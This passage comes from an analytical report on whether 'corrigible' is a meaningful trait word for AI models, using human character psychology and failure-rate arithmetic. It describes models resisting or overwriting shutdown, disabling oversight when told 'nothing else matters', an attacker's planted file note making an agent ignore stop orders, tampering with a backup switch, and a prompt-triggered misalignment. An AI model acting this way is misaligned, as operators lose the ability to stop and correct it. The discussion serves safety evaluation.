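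Situationists can also point out that Aristotle expected a brave person to stand firm in the most terrifying crises, not merely in frightening ones. If we exclude every stressful, ambiguous or unfamiliar situation, the ones left are mostly those in which nearly everybody behaves well, and these reveal little about anyone's character. A good test therefore has to be difficult without being incapacitating. Piovarchy's criterion gives some guidance on which situations are incapacitating, but people will disagree about particular cases. Some of Milgram's participants stopped, so the pressure cannot have incapacitated everyone.

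His argument is stronger for Milgram's laboratory than for Hartshorne and May's classrooms. The low correlations came from tests such as giving children the chance to change a few answers on a test paper. That is an ordinary temptation, and it is hard to believe that it left them unable to respond to reasons.

The argument also matters more for praise and blame than for assurance. If a bank clerk steals under extreme pressure, she may still be an honest woman whose honesty was blocked, and we may owe her some sympathy. But the bank has lost its money either way, and it wanted to know beforehand whether the pressures of the job could make her steal.

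### Averaging over many acts

Psychologists also object that the low correlations are between single acts, which are very noisy measurements. A child's score on one honesty test depends on whether she already knew the answers, who was sitting next to her and how much she cared about the result. If these influences differ from test to test, averaging many tests tends to cancel them out, while anything that affects all the tests remains. The psychologist Seymour Epstein was a leading advocate of this averaging, called aggregation, in the debate with Mischel.

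The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that any two tests have a correlation of $r$, and that we average $k$ of them. The expected correlation between this average and the average of another $k$ tests of the same sort is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Kristjánsson gives the correlation between Hartshorne and May's different kinds of honesty test as 0.227, or about 0.23. For nine tests,

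$$r_9 = \frac{9 \times 0.23}{1 + 8 \times 0.23} = \frac{2.07}{2.84} \approx 0.73,$$

and for twenty tests the result is $4.6 / 5.37 \approx 0.86$. So the same data that look hopeless one test at a time become respectable when we average them. If we compare two children on one test, the chance that a second test will rank them the same way is about 57%. If we compare their averages over twenty tests, the chance that another twenty will agree is about 83%.

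However, 0.86 is the correlation between one average and another. Somebody who has to decide whether to trust a child tomorrow wants to predict one act. The correlation between an average of $k$ tests and a single new test is lower:

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}.$$

| Number of tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
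| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Even with unlimited observations of a child's past, the correlation with her next act cannot exceed the square root of 0.23, which is about 0.48. Averaging removes chance influences on her past acts, but chance will also influence the next one. A correlation of 0.48 is still useful, since it is about twice what a single test gives and would let us correctly predict which of two children will act more honestly on the next occasion about two times in three.

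The formula also assumes that the new tests are like the old ones. If all twenty took place in classrooms, the average is weak evidence of how the child behaves at home or on the sports field.

Situations don't predict single acts perfectly either. In 1983 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some famous experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations between situation and behaviour. The correlations were around 0.4, no higher than a good average of someone's past behaviour can achieve. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris says he knows of no situationist who thinks situations determine behaviour almost completely.

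He objects that aggregation predicts a person's average behavior, when what matters is how they will act on a particular occasion. In his babysitter example, which Alzola quotes, parents who go out to dinner on Tuesday are predicting that the babysitter will not molest their children that evening, so they care about "the particular behavior" and not "the broad behavioral trend". A man who is kind on nearly every evening of his life has an excellent average, but he could still do something monstrous on one of them.

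*Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2017) replies that a person's average behavior predicts extreme single acts very well, so we can be confident that people with high averages do not commit heinous acts. To see how this could be true, suppose that each person's acts vary around their own average in a bell curve, and that one man's average is higher than another's by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the acts are spread). If the second man does something terrible on 2.3% of occasions, this modest difference in averages means the first will do so on only 0.13%, about one-seventeenth as often.

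That is a good reason to prefer the first man as a babysitter. But aggregation is much more useful for predicting behavior than for giving assurance about a particular evening. The calculation depends on the bell curve holding for very rare acts, which are the hardest to observe, and on Tuesday evening being like the evenings that went into the average. Most of Milgram's participants had presumably treated other people decently for years, but a record of those years would have contained nothing like his laboratory.

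### New accounts of what a trait is

Aggregation treats the variation in a person's behaviour as noise. Mischel came to think the variation itself was informative. In 1973 he complained that people had misread *Personality and Assessment* to mean that individual differences are unimportant. Over the following decades, he and Yuichi Shoda developed a theory based on if-then profiles.

The defenders' best-known evidence comes from a summer camp for children in treatment. Observers recorded how aggressive each child was in different situations, such as when another child teased or approached him, or when an adult warned him. One child was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another was likely to. Averaging each child's behavior over all the situations would have hidden that difference.

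Mischel and Shoda explain such profiles by a person's beliefs, desires, goals and ways of interpreting events. Each situation activates only some of these, so behaviour can change a great deal while the underlying system stays the same. They also distinguish the features an outsider would use to describe a situation from those that matter to the person in it. A man who hears criticism everywhere may experience the office and the bowling alley as the same situation and be equally defensive in both. The theory adds psychological detail to the argument about how people see their situation, and several philosophers have used it to defend virtue.

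The theory gives defenders of character traits little support without further evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a stable profile may consist entirely of local traits, and that a broad trait need not be a good one. Someone could reliably be gentle with his superiors and brutal with his subordinates. Harman and Doris could accept most of the theory and still deny that many people are honest or compassionate. The psychologist John Johnson has also complained that it merely relabels beliefs and desires. Still, it shows how a person's behavior can be predictable even when it is inconsistent across situations.

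William Fleeson's theory keeps broad traits but changes what they are supposed to predict, by treating each trait as a distribution of behaviour. An extrovert is sometimes quiet and a shy person is sometimes outgoing, but their behaviour varies around different averages. Much of the evidence comes from studies that ask people several times a day how they have just been behaving. Over a week or two, a typical person shows nearly every level of a trait such as extraversion, yet people's averages are very stable from week to week. This would explain why single acts correlate weakly while averages correlate well.

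The evidence for such broad traits is strongest for ordinary personality. Most personality psychologists now describe people by at least five dimensions, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Paris uses this research, known as the five-factor model, to argue against the stronger version of situationism. He argues that these traits are stable, apply across many situations and help to predict behaviour. He accepts that situations can outweigh them, and quotes the psychologist Daniel Nettle's observation that being in a cage with a wild bear is a strong predictor of fear. If Paris is right, most people have the kind of dispositions from which virtues could develop.

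But agreeableness is not compassion, and a conscientious person may work diligently for a bad cause. Much of the research also relies on self-reports, and Doris cites work that found little or no correlation between these and directly observed behaviour. Asking people how they behaved an hour ago is probably better than asking what they are like in general, but they still have to judge their own conduct, and most people would rather not report that they were cruel. Fleeson and Jayawickreme think models like theirs could be extended to virtues, but the case for virtues is much less developed than the case for ordinary personality traits.

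Christian Miller accepts that most people lack virtues but thinks they still have broad traits. He calls these mixed traits, because they combine good and bad dispositions and are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. In the experiment with the screaming woman, most people who were alone tried to help, so they cannot have been indifferent to her. People who sat with an unresponsive stranger often failed to help. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver attribute failures like these to a fear of embarrassment, which they think is far stronger than people realise. Someone who wants to help but dreads looking foolish might help when alone and sit still beside the stranger, and the same combination could affect how she behaves at work or in the street.

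Miller draws on a large body of research on helping, so his theory doesn't depend on a single experiment. But he concedes more than Fleeson does. If nearly everyone's character is mixed, most of our everyday judgements that people are honest or cruel are false. Westra thinks this goes too far (*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*), and argues that the evidence doesn't support a key prediction of Miller's theory and that our judgements of character do converge on real psychological properties. If so, "honest" describes something real about a person, though it may be a tendency to be more truthful than average rather than the reliable trait Doris defines.

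### What both sides now accept

Few psychologists would now defend the strongest claims of the 1970s, and Mischel himself called it wasteful to debate whether the person or the situation matters more. Doris, who has always allowed for local traits, agrees that behaviour results from an interaction between person and situation. Many of his critics accept that full virtue is uncommon and that social pressure can make decent people do terrible things. Defenders of aggregation favour it because they agree that one act poorly predicts the next, especially when the situation has changed.

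The remaining disagreement is partly about what causes a stable average. A child who does well on twenty different honesty tests may have a single disposition to be honest, or she may have a dozen narrower ones, such as a fear of her teacher and a dislike of losing her friends' respect, each of which affects several of the tests. Her average could be equally stable either way, and the Spearman–Brown formula would give the same result. The difference would show if she moved to a new school with a teacher she didn't fear and friends who admired a clever cheat.

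## The view that human inconsistency lowers the bar for models

Whatever philosophers decide about character, people go on calling each other honest, and they rarely mean that the person never lapses. The first view of corrigibility starts from this habit. I­t rests on what one could call the parity argument, because it treats people and models alike:

1. We rightly call many people honest.
2. Those people are not perfectly consistent. Their honesty varies with the situation, and most of them have lapsed at some time.
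3. So someone can have a trait without showing it on every occasion that calls for it.
4. "Corrigible" is a trait word like "honest", and we should not apply it more strictly to models than we apply "honest" to people.
5. So a model that sometimes resists correction may still be corrigible.

No author seems to have applied this argument to corrigibility. The nearest work is probably *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which bases its tests of models on situationist experiments but takes no side in the debate about human character. The best support for the argument therefore comes from philosophers writing about human virtue.

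The conclusion is only that a single refusal isn't enough to show that a model is not corrigible. It doesn't settle how many refusals are too many.

### Virtue that falls short

Robert Adams and Daniel Russell both think that ordinary people can have real virtues despite the experiments. In *A theory of virtue* (Adams, 2010), a short introduction to his book of the same name, Adams holds that there are real virtues that are "not extremely rare" and appear in many actual lives, so he does not rely on the reply that virtue is rare. The parity argument depends on something like his position, since step 1 is false if hardly anyone is honest.

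Adams defines virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", which means favouring good things in an excellent way, in attitude as well as in action. According to Bradley's review of *A Theory of Virtue*, Adams reconciles this definition with the experiments by treating virtues as modular and frail. They are modular because they divide into smaller virtues for different kinds of situation. Courage, for example, can be physical or moral, and a soldier who is brave under fire may never dare to contradict his colonel. They are frail because a powerful situation can overcome them. Adams thinks virtues are still excellent despite this. On his account, a man who went to 450 volts in Milgram's laboratory may have had real kindness that gave way under pressure.

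Suppose that, when told to stop, a model nearly always does so if it is fixing bugs but often carries on if it is halfway through a long research project. If corrigibility is like the virtues as Adams describes them, this model's corrigibility is fragmentary but real.

An essay in Church Life Journal quotes Adams's phrase "frail and fragmentary" and calls the position defensible, but objects that it concedes a great deal to the situationists, who argued against traits that operate across situations. The objection seems right, because Doris could accept most of what Adams says about how people behave and call the fragments local traits, though Adams adds a reason to admire them.

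Russell (2009) supports the view differently, by holding in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues* that virtue comes in degrees. According to a column about the book in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE, he calls virtue a "vague satis concept", from the Latin for "enough". In his view, nobody fully possesses even one virtue. To be virtuous is to be virtuous enough, and "enough" has no definite threshold. The perfectly virtuous person is an idealised model that gives the scale its meaning, much as a perfect score gives meaning to the marks below it.

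A fully corrigible system would meet all four of the conditions set by Soares and colleagues in every situation. A model could fall short of that and still deserve to be called corrigible, though each refusal to stop would count as a shortcoming. This is the most attractive version of the parity argument because it lowers the standard for calling a model corrigible without excusing its refusals.

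Some of the inconsistency Russell allows for has no counterpart in shutdown, however. He thinks of a virtue as a steady way of adjusting to circumstances, so it may lead to different acts in different cases. A generous woman might lend money to one friend and refuse another because she thinks the loan would ruin him. A plain, properly authorised order to stop leaves much less to judge, so if a model obeys it in one task but not in another, the difference is usually just a failure.

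### Perhaps neither people nor models

Harman and Doris would reject step 1, since they think most people lack traits like honesty. If they are right, treating people and models alike means not calling most people honest or models corrigible. We could treat them alike by being generous to both or strict with both, and parity isn't a reason to choose one over the other. Philosophers who say that virtue is rare don't support step 1 either, since they also think most people lack it.

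The evidence about cheating makes step 1 look less secure. The essay in Church Life Journal, drawing on work by Christian Miller, reports that 60–80% of college students, depending on the survey, admit to cheating at least a little when they have the chance. Signing an honour code just before a test, or sitting in front of a mirror, has reduced cheating by as much as 90%. But students who cheat typically cheat much less than they could get away with. Many people would hesitate to call such a student either honest or a cheat. Miller's notion of a mixed trait fits her well, and by parity a model that usually stops would also have a mixed trait, and so be neither corrigible nor incorrigible.

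A defender can reply that step 1 uses "honest" in its weaker everyday sense, and that many people are honest in that sense. This saves the argument but weakens its conclusion, because the model would then be corrigible only in a similarly everyday sense, which covers its ordinary tasks but not the hard cases that worry developers.

A better reply is that step 3 doesn't depend on people. A reliable car sometimes fails to start, and a fragile glass occasionally survives a fall. Words for dispositions in general allow exceptions, so a model could have lapses and still be corrigible even if no human had ever been honest.

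This saves the conclusion but makes human inconsistency irrelevant to it. It also shows that the number of exceptions a word allows depends on what we are relying on. We call a car reliable if it starts on 99 mornings out of 100, but we wouldn't call a parachute reliable if it opened 99 times out of 100. Step 4 assumes that "corrigible" should allow as many exceptions as "honest", and neither Adams nor Russell gives a reason to think so.

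### Why assurance needs a higher bar

Adams tolerates frail virtue because he rejects defining virtue by its benefits. He argues that the good benevolence does for other people is not enough to make it a virtue, since it must also be excellent in itself. Kindness that fails under pressure can therefore still deserve praise. Developers, however, want corrigibility mainly for its benefits. If a model's disposition to stop fails just when somebody badly needs the model to stop, the disposition's excellence in itself does little to make up for the failure.

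Russell's idea of "enough" carries over more easily, but the threshold has to change. STRUCTURE magazine points out that engineers use such concepts constantly, because a structure only needs to be strong enough. A railway bridge needs to be far stronger than a garden shed.

To see how high the threshold might be, suppose that a model fails to stop after 0.3% of requests. That is about the upper limit for the two most compliant models in the main tests by Biyani and colleagues. Suppose also that its operator makes 1,000 requests and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is

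$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} = 1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95,$$

or 95%, and the average number of failures is three. To reduce the chance to 5%, the model would have to fail after only about one request in 20,000.

Many of these failures would do no harm. The agent might, for example, finish a repair that nobody needs any more. But operators also order a stop when they see the agent deleting the wrong files, and one failure then can do more harm than the other 999 requests prevented. We would think very well of a person who kept 997 promises out of 1,000, but whether 997 stops out of 1,000 is good enough depends on how much harm the three failures do.

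The defender of parity can answer that we don't rely on character alone for people either. A bank may sincerely call its clerks honest and still require two keys for the vault. The essay in Church Life Journal borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term "moral exoskeletons" for the norms, relationships and institutions that influence how members of a religious community behave. An operator could do something similar by keeping a second way to stop the agent, such as cutting off its access to the computer. If this works 99% of the time, whether or not the agent obeyed, both methods fail in $0.003 \times 0.01 = 0.00003$ of requests. The chance of at least one double failure in 1,000 requests is about 3%.

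This is a good answer in practice, but it depends on the two methods failing independently. An agent that ignores an order to stop may also have interfered with the second switch, which is one reason Soares and colleagues included safety measures in their definition. The answer also makes our assurance depend on the whole arrangement around the model rather than on the model itself. We can still call the model corrigible, provided nobody takes the word as a reason to remove the second switch.

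*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) predicts that people will soon want AI agents to have a consistent character across varied situations, including decisions with no single correct answer, as well as a very low share of harmful answers. The prediction is not specifically about shutdown, but it goes against the idea that we should expect as little consistency from models as we do from one another.

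### When failures cluster

The calculation above treats the 1,000 failures or successes as independent, like rolls of a die. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which each query has its own probability $p_i$ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

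They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

Suppose our model ignores 30% of requests to stop while it is moving a database, and obeys all others. If 1% of all requests arrive during such work, the overall failure rate is still 0.3%. If an operator's 1,000 requests are a random sample of all requests, about ten will arrive during database work and the model will ignore about three of those. The chance of at least one failure is still 95%.

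If each operator instead does only one kind of work, 99 operators in 100 never see a failure, while the other sees about 300 in 1,000 requests. A randomly chosen operator's chance of seeing at least one failure falls from 95% to 1%, even though the average number of failures per operator is still three. Calling the model "corrigible" would be an understatement for most operators but plainly false for the one who sees the failures.

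Clustering also makes failures easier to miss. If 1% of operators do database work and a tester takes recorded sessions from 50 operators chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes no database work is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. Sending more requests within the same sessions wouldn't lower that chance. Biyani and colleagues account for clustering by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error, but no statistical method can reveal a kind of task that is missing from the sample.

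Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, rather than checking once whether it does. They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities to the worst query that a much larger set would contain. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A developer could try the same method with requests to stop. However, it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so if the tests contained no database work, the forecast would not cover it.

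Once somebody has found a cluster of failures, it is much easier to deal with than scattered ones. If the failures involve databases, the operator can keep the model away from them, just as friends of a man who lies only about his drinking learn not to rely on his word about it. Judging models by the standard we use for people favours the model here, since we forgive people a weakness that we know how to avoid.

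### People who want the model to fail

So far the situations have arisen by chance. But a thief who has taken over an agent may want it to keep running after its owner orders it to stop, and he can look for a situation in which it will. He might plant a note in a file the agent will read, claiming that any order to stop that day is a forgery. The owner can learn little about this danger from the average failure rate. Biyani and colleagues used six fixed wordings of the request and did not search for circumstances that would make a model disobey.

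Repetition makes the thief's job easier. Jones and colleagues note that seemingly ineffective ways of getting harmful answers from a model can work if somebody samples enough responses. If a planted note makes the model ignore an order 1% of the time, 300 tries give the thief a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$ chance of at least one success. A bank clerk would catch on to a con man repeating the same trick long before the 300th try, but a model often has no memory of earlier tries, so the operator has to notice them.

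Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. They have the same parameters, so given the same settings and text, they have the same probability of each response. Human clerks differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. Even in Milgram's laboratory, some participants refused to go on.

This matters whenever an institution uses one person to check another. If a thief's trick works on one clerk in ten, and a vault needs two clerks to open it, the trick will fool both about 1% of the time, provided the clerks' weaknesses are unrelated. If the clerks are instead two copies of a model, and there is a 10% chance that the thief has found a text that always works on that model, his chance of success is 10%, the same as with one copy. The text will also work everywhere else that model is in use.

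People are less varied than this comparison suggests. A single procedure made most of Milgram's participants obey to the end. Copying also helps the people who defend a model. They can run a suspicious situation thousands of times before release, and when they find a weakness, they can correct it in every copy they control.

Like Doris, Russell thinks people should choose their situations with care. A language model has much less control over where it works, so avoiding risky situations is mostly up to its operator, who can, for example, limit which files it reads and give it a way to check who sent an order.

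These precautions should stop accidents and casual attackers. They are less effective against a determined attacker, because he needs only one text that works, while the testers have to find every such text before he does. If they fix the weakness he was using, he can look for another.

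## The view that trait talk about models is misleading

The parity argument assumes that it makes sense to call a model "corrigible" and concerns only how strictly to use the word. The second view is that the word itself may be misleading when applied to a model. People tend to judge character from too little behaviour and with too little regard for circumstances. Someone who reads a few transcripts in which a model stops when told to, and concludes that it is corrigible, may be making the same mistake. This argument is a reconstruction based on work on people, robots and personality tests for models.

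### The fundamental attribution error

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave people essays for and against Fidel Castro and asked what the writers really thought of him. Even when readers knew a coin toss had decided each writer's side, they rated those who praised Castro as more favourable to him on average.

In 1977 Lee Ross, another psychologist, named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. According to Stanford's obituary, he had noticed how different asking questions is from answering them, since the questioner can choose topics he knows about. In his 1977 paper, Ross argued more broadly that people overlook circumstances when they explain behaviour. Jones found the phrase "overly provocative and somewhat misleading", though he joked that he was angry not to have thought of it first. Harman blames the error for the widespread belief in character traits.

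The essay result has replicated very well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) had 7,197 people read a student's essay on the death penalty, then told them that the student had been given no choice of side. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), readers rated the student's true attitude at 10.98 on average when the essay supported the death penalty and 4.45 when it opposed it. A randomly chosen reader of the supporting essay had about a 90% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the opposing one.

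Ross's broader claim is much less secure. In 1986 Seymour Epstein reported that people's estimates of how strongly different behaviours correlate matched the measured correlations well, and that people allowed sensibly for aggregation. A 2006 meta-analysis cast doubt on whether people generally prefer to explain behaviour by character, but not on the narrower finding that they infer lasting attitudes from behaviour in one situation. Culture may matter too. In the study that Klein and colleagues repeated, American students rated the two writers' attitudes 7.5 points apart, while Japanese students rated them 2.3 points apart.

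It isn't clear that the readers were making an error. A student who has to defend the death penalty may happen to believe in it, and a persuasive essay is some evidence that he does. Kupperman (2001) makes a related point in *The Indispensability of Character*, replying to Harman's denial that character traits exist. He writes that if virtue means something close to perfection, it is plausibly an error to infer it from a few good acts. But we call someone a good philosopher despite the occasional bad argument, and by that looser standard the inference may be reasonable.

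Kupperman's reply helps people who use "corrigible" loosely, but not anyone who wants assurance, because assurance does require something close to perfection. By his own account, a few transcripts are then far too little evidence.

### Judging machines from a few examples

People judge machines similarly, and with more confidence. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 American adults a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and viewers were told whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it. They then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

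When the position was assigned, viewers rated the beliefs of the student who spoke in favour and the student who spoke against 1.3 points apart. For the robot, the gap was 3.2 points. Viewers were also more confident in their judgements about the robot. The robot, Pepper, was reciting a script and is not a language model, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to think that people allow for circumstances more carefully when a machine is speaking.

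Researchers can make the mistake as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether models scheme, which means pursuing unwanted goals covertly, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's well-known 16-sign sentence was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also has too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and too little theory about what would count as evidence.

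One experiment they discuss resembles the Castro essays. Researchers told models to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that "Nothing else matters". The models then found information that their developers wanted something else, and some took unethical steps to achieve their goal, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Anyone who calls such a model power-hungry ignores that the experimenters told it to be single-minded. But the result still shows that an instruction like this can be enough to make a model disable its oversight, just as Milgram's experiments showed what an insistent scientist could get people to do.

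The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, who counted refusals over many thousands of trials. The problem of narrow circumstances remains, though, because every trial came from recorded software work.

### Six criteria for a personality trait

The sceptic can also argue that models lack what a trait requires. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) took six characteristics that psychologists commonly expect of a personality trait and asked whether models show them when answering questionnaires about the five broad dimensions of human personality. They reviewed other researchers' results, without running new experiments, and concluded that models fully meet none of the six. They do not discuss corrigibility, so the last column of the table gives this report's own assessment of how much each criterion matters to corrigibility.

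| Characteristic of a human trait | Evidence on models, according to Zierahn and colleagues | Does a claim of corrigibility need it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is an internal factor | Mixed; answers may mainly reflect patterns of words | Not for prediction on familiar tasks, but it matters for assurance |
| It is stable over time | Limited and inconclusive | Yes |
| It is consistent over situations | Minimal; answers shift with the prompt, assigned personality and conversation partner | Yes, over the range the claim covers |
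| It differs between individuals | Limited; most models give similar, socially desirable answers | No |
| It influences behaviour | Mixed; models' self-descriptions do not reliably predict what they do | Yes |
| It summarises behaviour well | Poor; human trait words fit models badly | Yes, but corrigibility is not a human trait word |

Psychologists care about differences between individuals because they want to tell people apart. A developer would be happy for every model to stop every time it is told to. Psychologists define cross-situational consistency by comparing how individuals rank in different situations, so it could not be measured if no model ever failed.

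The objection that trait words were made for humans works well against questionnaires. Zierahn and colleagues quote the item "I am the life of the party", which makes no sense for a model, and report that models often refuse to answer such items. The objection applies less to corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues originally defined for artificial agents. But the word will still be a poor summary of a model's behavior if models that accept shutdown often manipulate their operators.

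Whether corrigibility needs an internal factor depends on how far we want to extrapolate. An operator whose work closely resembles the tests can use a model's record without knowing why it stopped. The reason matters for unfamiliar work, because two models with identical records might have stopped for different reasons, one because it defers to its operator and the other because it has learned to respond to a particular wording. Image recognition has a similar problem. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) explains that networks which sometimes beat people at naming objects can fail on images that look unchanged to a human, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

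The evidence on behaviour should worry anyone who measures corrigibility with multiple-choice questions, as *OPIUM* does. Stability over time is fairly easy to check by running the same test again, provided the developer hasn't changed the model.

The remaining issue is consistency across situations, where the sceptic's case is strongest. If changing the prompt can alter a model's apparent personality, it might also alter whether the model stops when told to. The studies under review mostly concern answers to personality tests, so they give a reason to test for this effect on shutdown but don't demonstrate it.

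Zierahn and colleagues object to applying human traits to models without checking that they fit. They think models may have stable characteristics of their own, and suggest "instruction adherence strictness" as one candidate. That is close to corrigibility, although a model that strictly followed everyone's instructions would obey a thief as readily as its operator.

### Does the trait belong to the model or to a character?

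A novelist can write convincing lines for a murderer without being murderous. Language models can also write for many characters, and on one view the helpful assistant that users talk to is one of them. If so, a transcript in which the assistant agrees to stop is evidence about the assistant's character, and calling the model corrigible mistakenly attributes a character's trait to its author.

Marks and colleagues defend a version of this view, which they trace to earlier writers including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, whose *Role play with large language models* appeared in Nature in 2023. The idea fitted early assistants especially well. In 2021 researchers could create an assistant by giving fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant to a model that only predicted text and letting it continue the pattern, and different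 conversations would have produced a different character.

Developers now train the assistant's character into the model. Marks and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to attribute beliefs or goals to the model itself, but they think it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. They also think this helps predict what the Assistant will do in new situations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions recognisable in different contexts. Many characters a model plays would not qualify, but the assistant is meant to, because developers design it to have particular values and traits.

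If training does fix one character, trait words have something to refer to. An operator then needs to know how reliably the Assistant stops and how reliably the model keeps playing the Assistant. Suppose that the Assistant ignores one request in 1,000, but that in 2% of long conversations the model slips into another character, who ignores half. The overall failure rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.5 \approx 0.011,$$

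or 1.1%, which is eleven times the Assistant's own rate.

Such slips do happen. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to how Assistant-like they are. According to Marks and colleagues, emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of this direction. Researchers can also push a model that way by altering its internal activity. In one example in the paper, Google's Gemma 2 27B was told to act as a judge. It normally called itself "Judge LawBot, an AI", but it said "I am the gavel" when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant.

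Some tendencies seem to belong to the model whichever character it plays. *EigenBench* (2025), which scores models on how well they reflect a set of values, gave each of five models five different personas. The persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21%. These shares would change with different personas, and the scores are not about shutdown, but the model clearly made some difference. *ANIMASK* (2026), which replays scenes from stories with different models in the same roles, similarly concludes that the persona settles who the character is but "the model sets how far the character will go".

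Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model had typically given the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote in the user's voice.

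Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles whether a model could have goals of its own and play the Assistant only as a mask. If it did, even a perfect understanding of the Assistant would not tell us when the model might stop playing it. If the model is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, understanding the Assistant might be enough. This uncertainty is a better reason for caution about calling a model "corrigible" than the fact that the Assistant is a character, because an operator wants the whole system to stop, whichever part of it is responsible for stopping.

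### What a claim of corrigibility commits us to

People who call a model corrigible can reply that they are making no claim about inner personality. They may mean only that it stops when an authorised person tells it to, which fits the behavioural definition of a trait that Ward and colleagues use. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people already talk about robots in this way, perhaps thinking like behavioural psychologists about robots and like social psychologists about other people. They doubt that it is an error to assume that a robot's attitude matches its behaviour, since present robots have no private opinions that could differ from what they do.

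This reply answers objections about inner life, but the attribution error can also produce wrong predictions. Someone who infers from Pepper's speech that it will oppose legalisation tomorrow is wrong if its operator loads a different script overnight, whether or not Pepper has opinions. Likewise, a purely behavioural claim that a model is corrigible can be false because the model behaves differently on untested tasks.

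Another reply is that scepticism about trait words applies equally to alarming ones. If a few transcripts cannot show that a model is corrigible, they cannot show that it is "incorrigible" or "power-seeking" either. Summerfield and colleagues direct most of their criticism at alarming claims, including reports that models overwrote a shutdown command partway through a set of maths problems. But they say the methods are too weak to support strong claims "either way", so a sceptic cannot use their paper to show that models are safe.

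The symmetry is not complete, because some trait descriptions are weaker than others. Kupperman points out that a person can be "capable of great cruelty" even if there is no occasion on which they are more likely than not to be cruel. "Capable of resisting shutdown" is similarly weak, so a few well-controlled cases can establish it. When people call a model "corrigible" to give assurance, they mean that such cases hardly ever occur, which a few transcripts cannot show. "Power-seeking" usually means a general tendency to acquire power, so it requires evidence as broad as "corrigible" does.

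The hardest question for the sceptic is what should replace trait talk. A report that Qwen stopped in 99.1% of the tests built from bug-fixing tasks covers only those tests. Its operator wants to know what it will do on tomorrow's job, and any forecast assumes that something about the model will carry over from the tests. Zierahn and colleagues recommend studying "contextual robustness" and "prompt sensitivity" instead of human traits. These are easier to measure and don't suggest a human personality, but they are still dispositions, and a model that is robust to the prompts in a test may not be robust to others.

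Doris advises predicting that a person will do what most others would. An operator who applied this advice to models would predict less well by disregarding which model was running. In the command-line tests, Qwen ignored requests to stop about forty times as often as GPT-5.6-Sol did.

Generalising from a model's behaviour on a test is still risky. Qureshi describes work by the researcher Owain Evans in which a model was trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. The model behaved normally in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. An evaluator who never mentioned the sea would have given it a good report, whether the report used the word "aligned" or a percentage. But people can easily repeat the word "corrigible" without mentioning a test, whereas a percentage usually comes with the name of the test that produced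 it, so a reader can ask what the test left out.

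## The view that corrigibility should be ascribed situation by situation

On the third view, the word "corrigible" should also specify the kind of situation it covers. Somebody who holds this view might say, "This model stops when an authenticated operator asks it to during coding tasks," rather than calling the model corrigible. That claim is much narrower, but people can check it, and an operator who wants the model for other work can see that the claim doesn't cover that work.

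Claims of this kind follow Doris's account of human character. *Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006), which criticizes that account, gives "office-party-temperance" as an example of the local traits it allows. A man might have this trait and still drink too much at family gatherings. A full list of his local traits would resemble an if-then profile. An operator could draw up a similar list for a model, noting, for example, that it stops when she asks it to during a bug fix but sometimes finishes first if it is moving a database.

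Such a list also removes the need for a single threshold. An operator might accept one failure in 100 requests when an agent is drafting emails, but no more than one in 100,000 when it is moving money.

### A trait as a score

Ward and colleagues give a formal definition of a model's traits that fits this view well. Applied to stopping on request, it works as follows:

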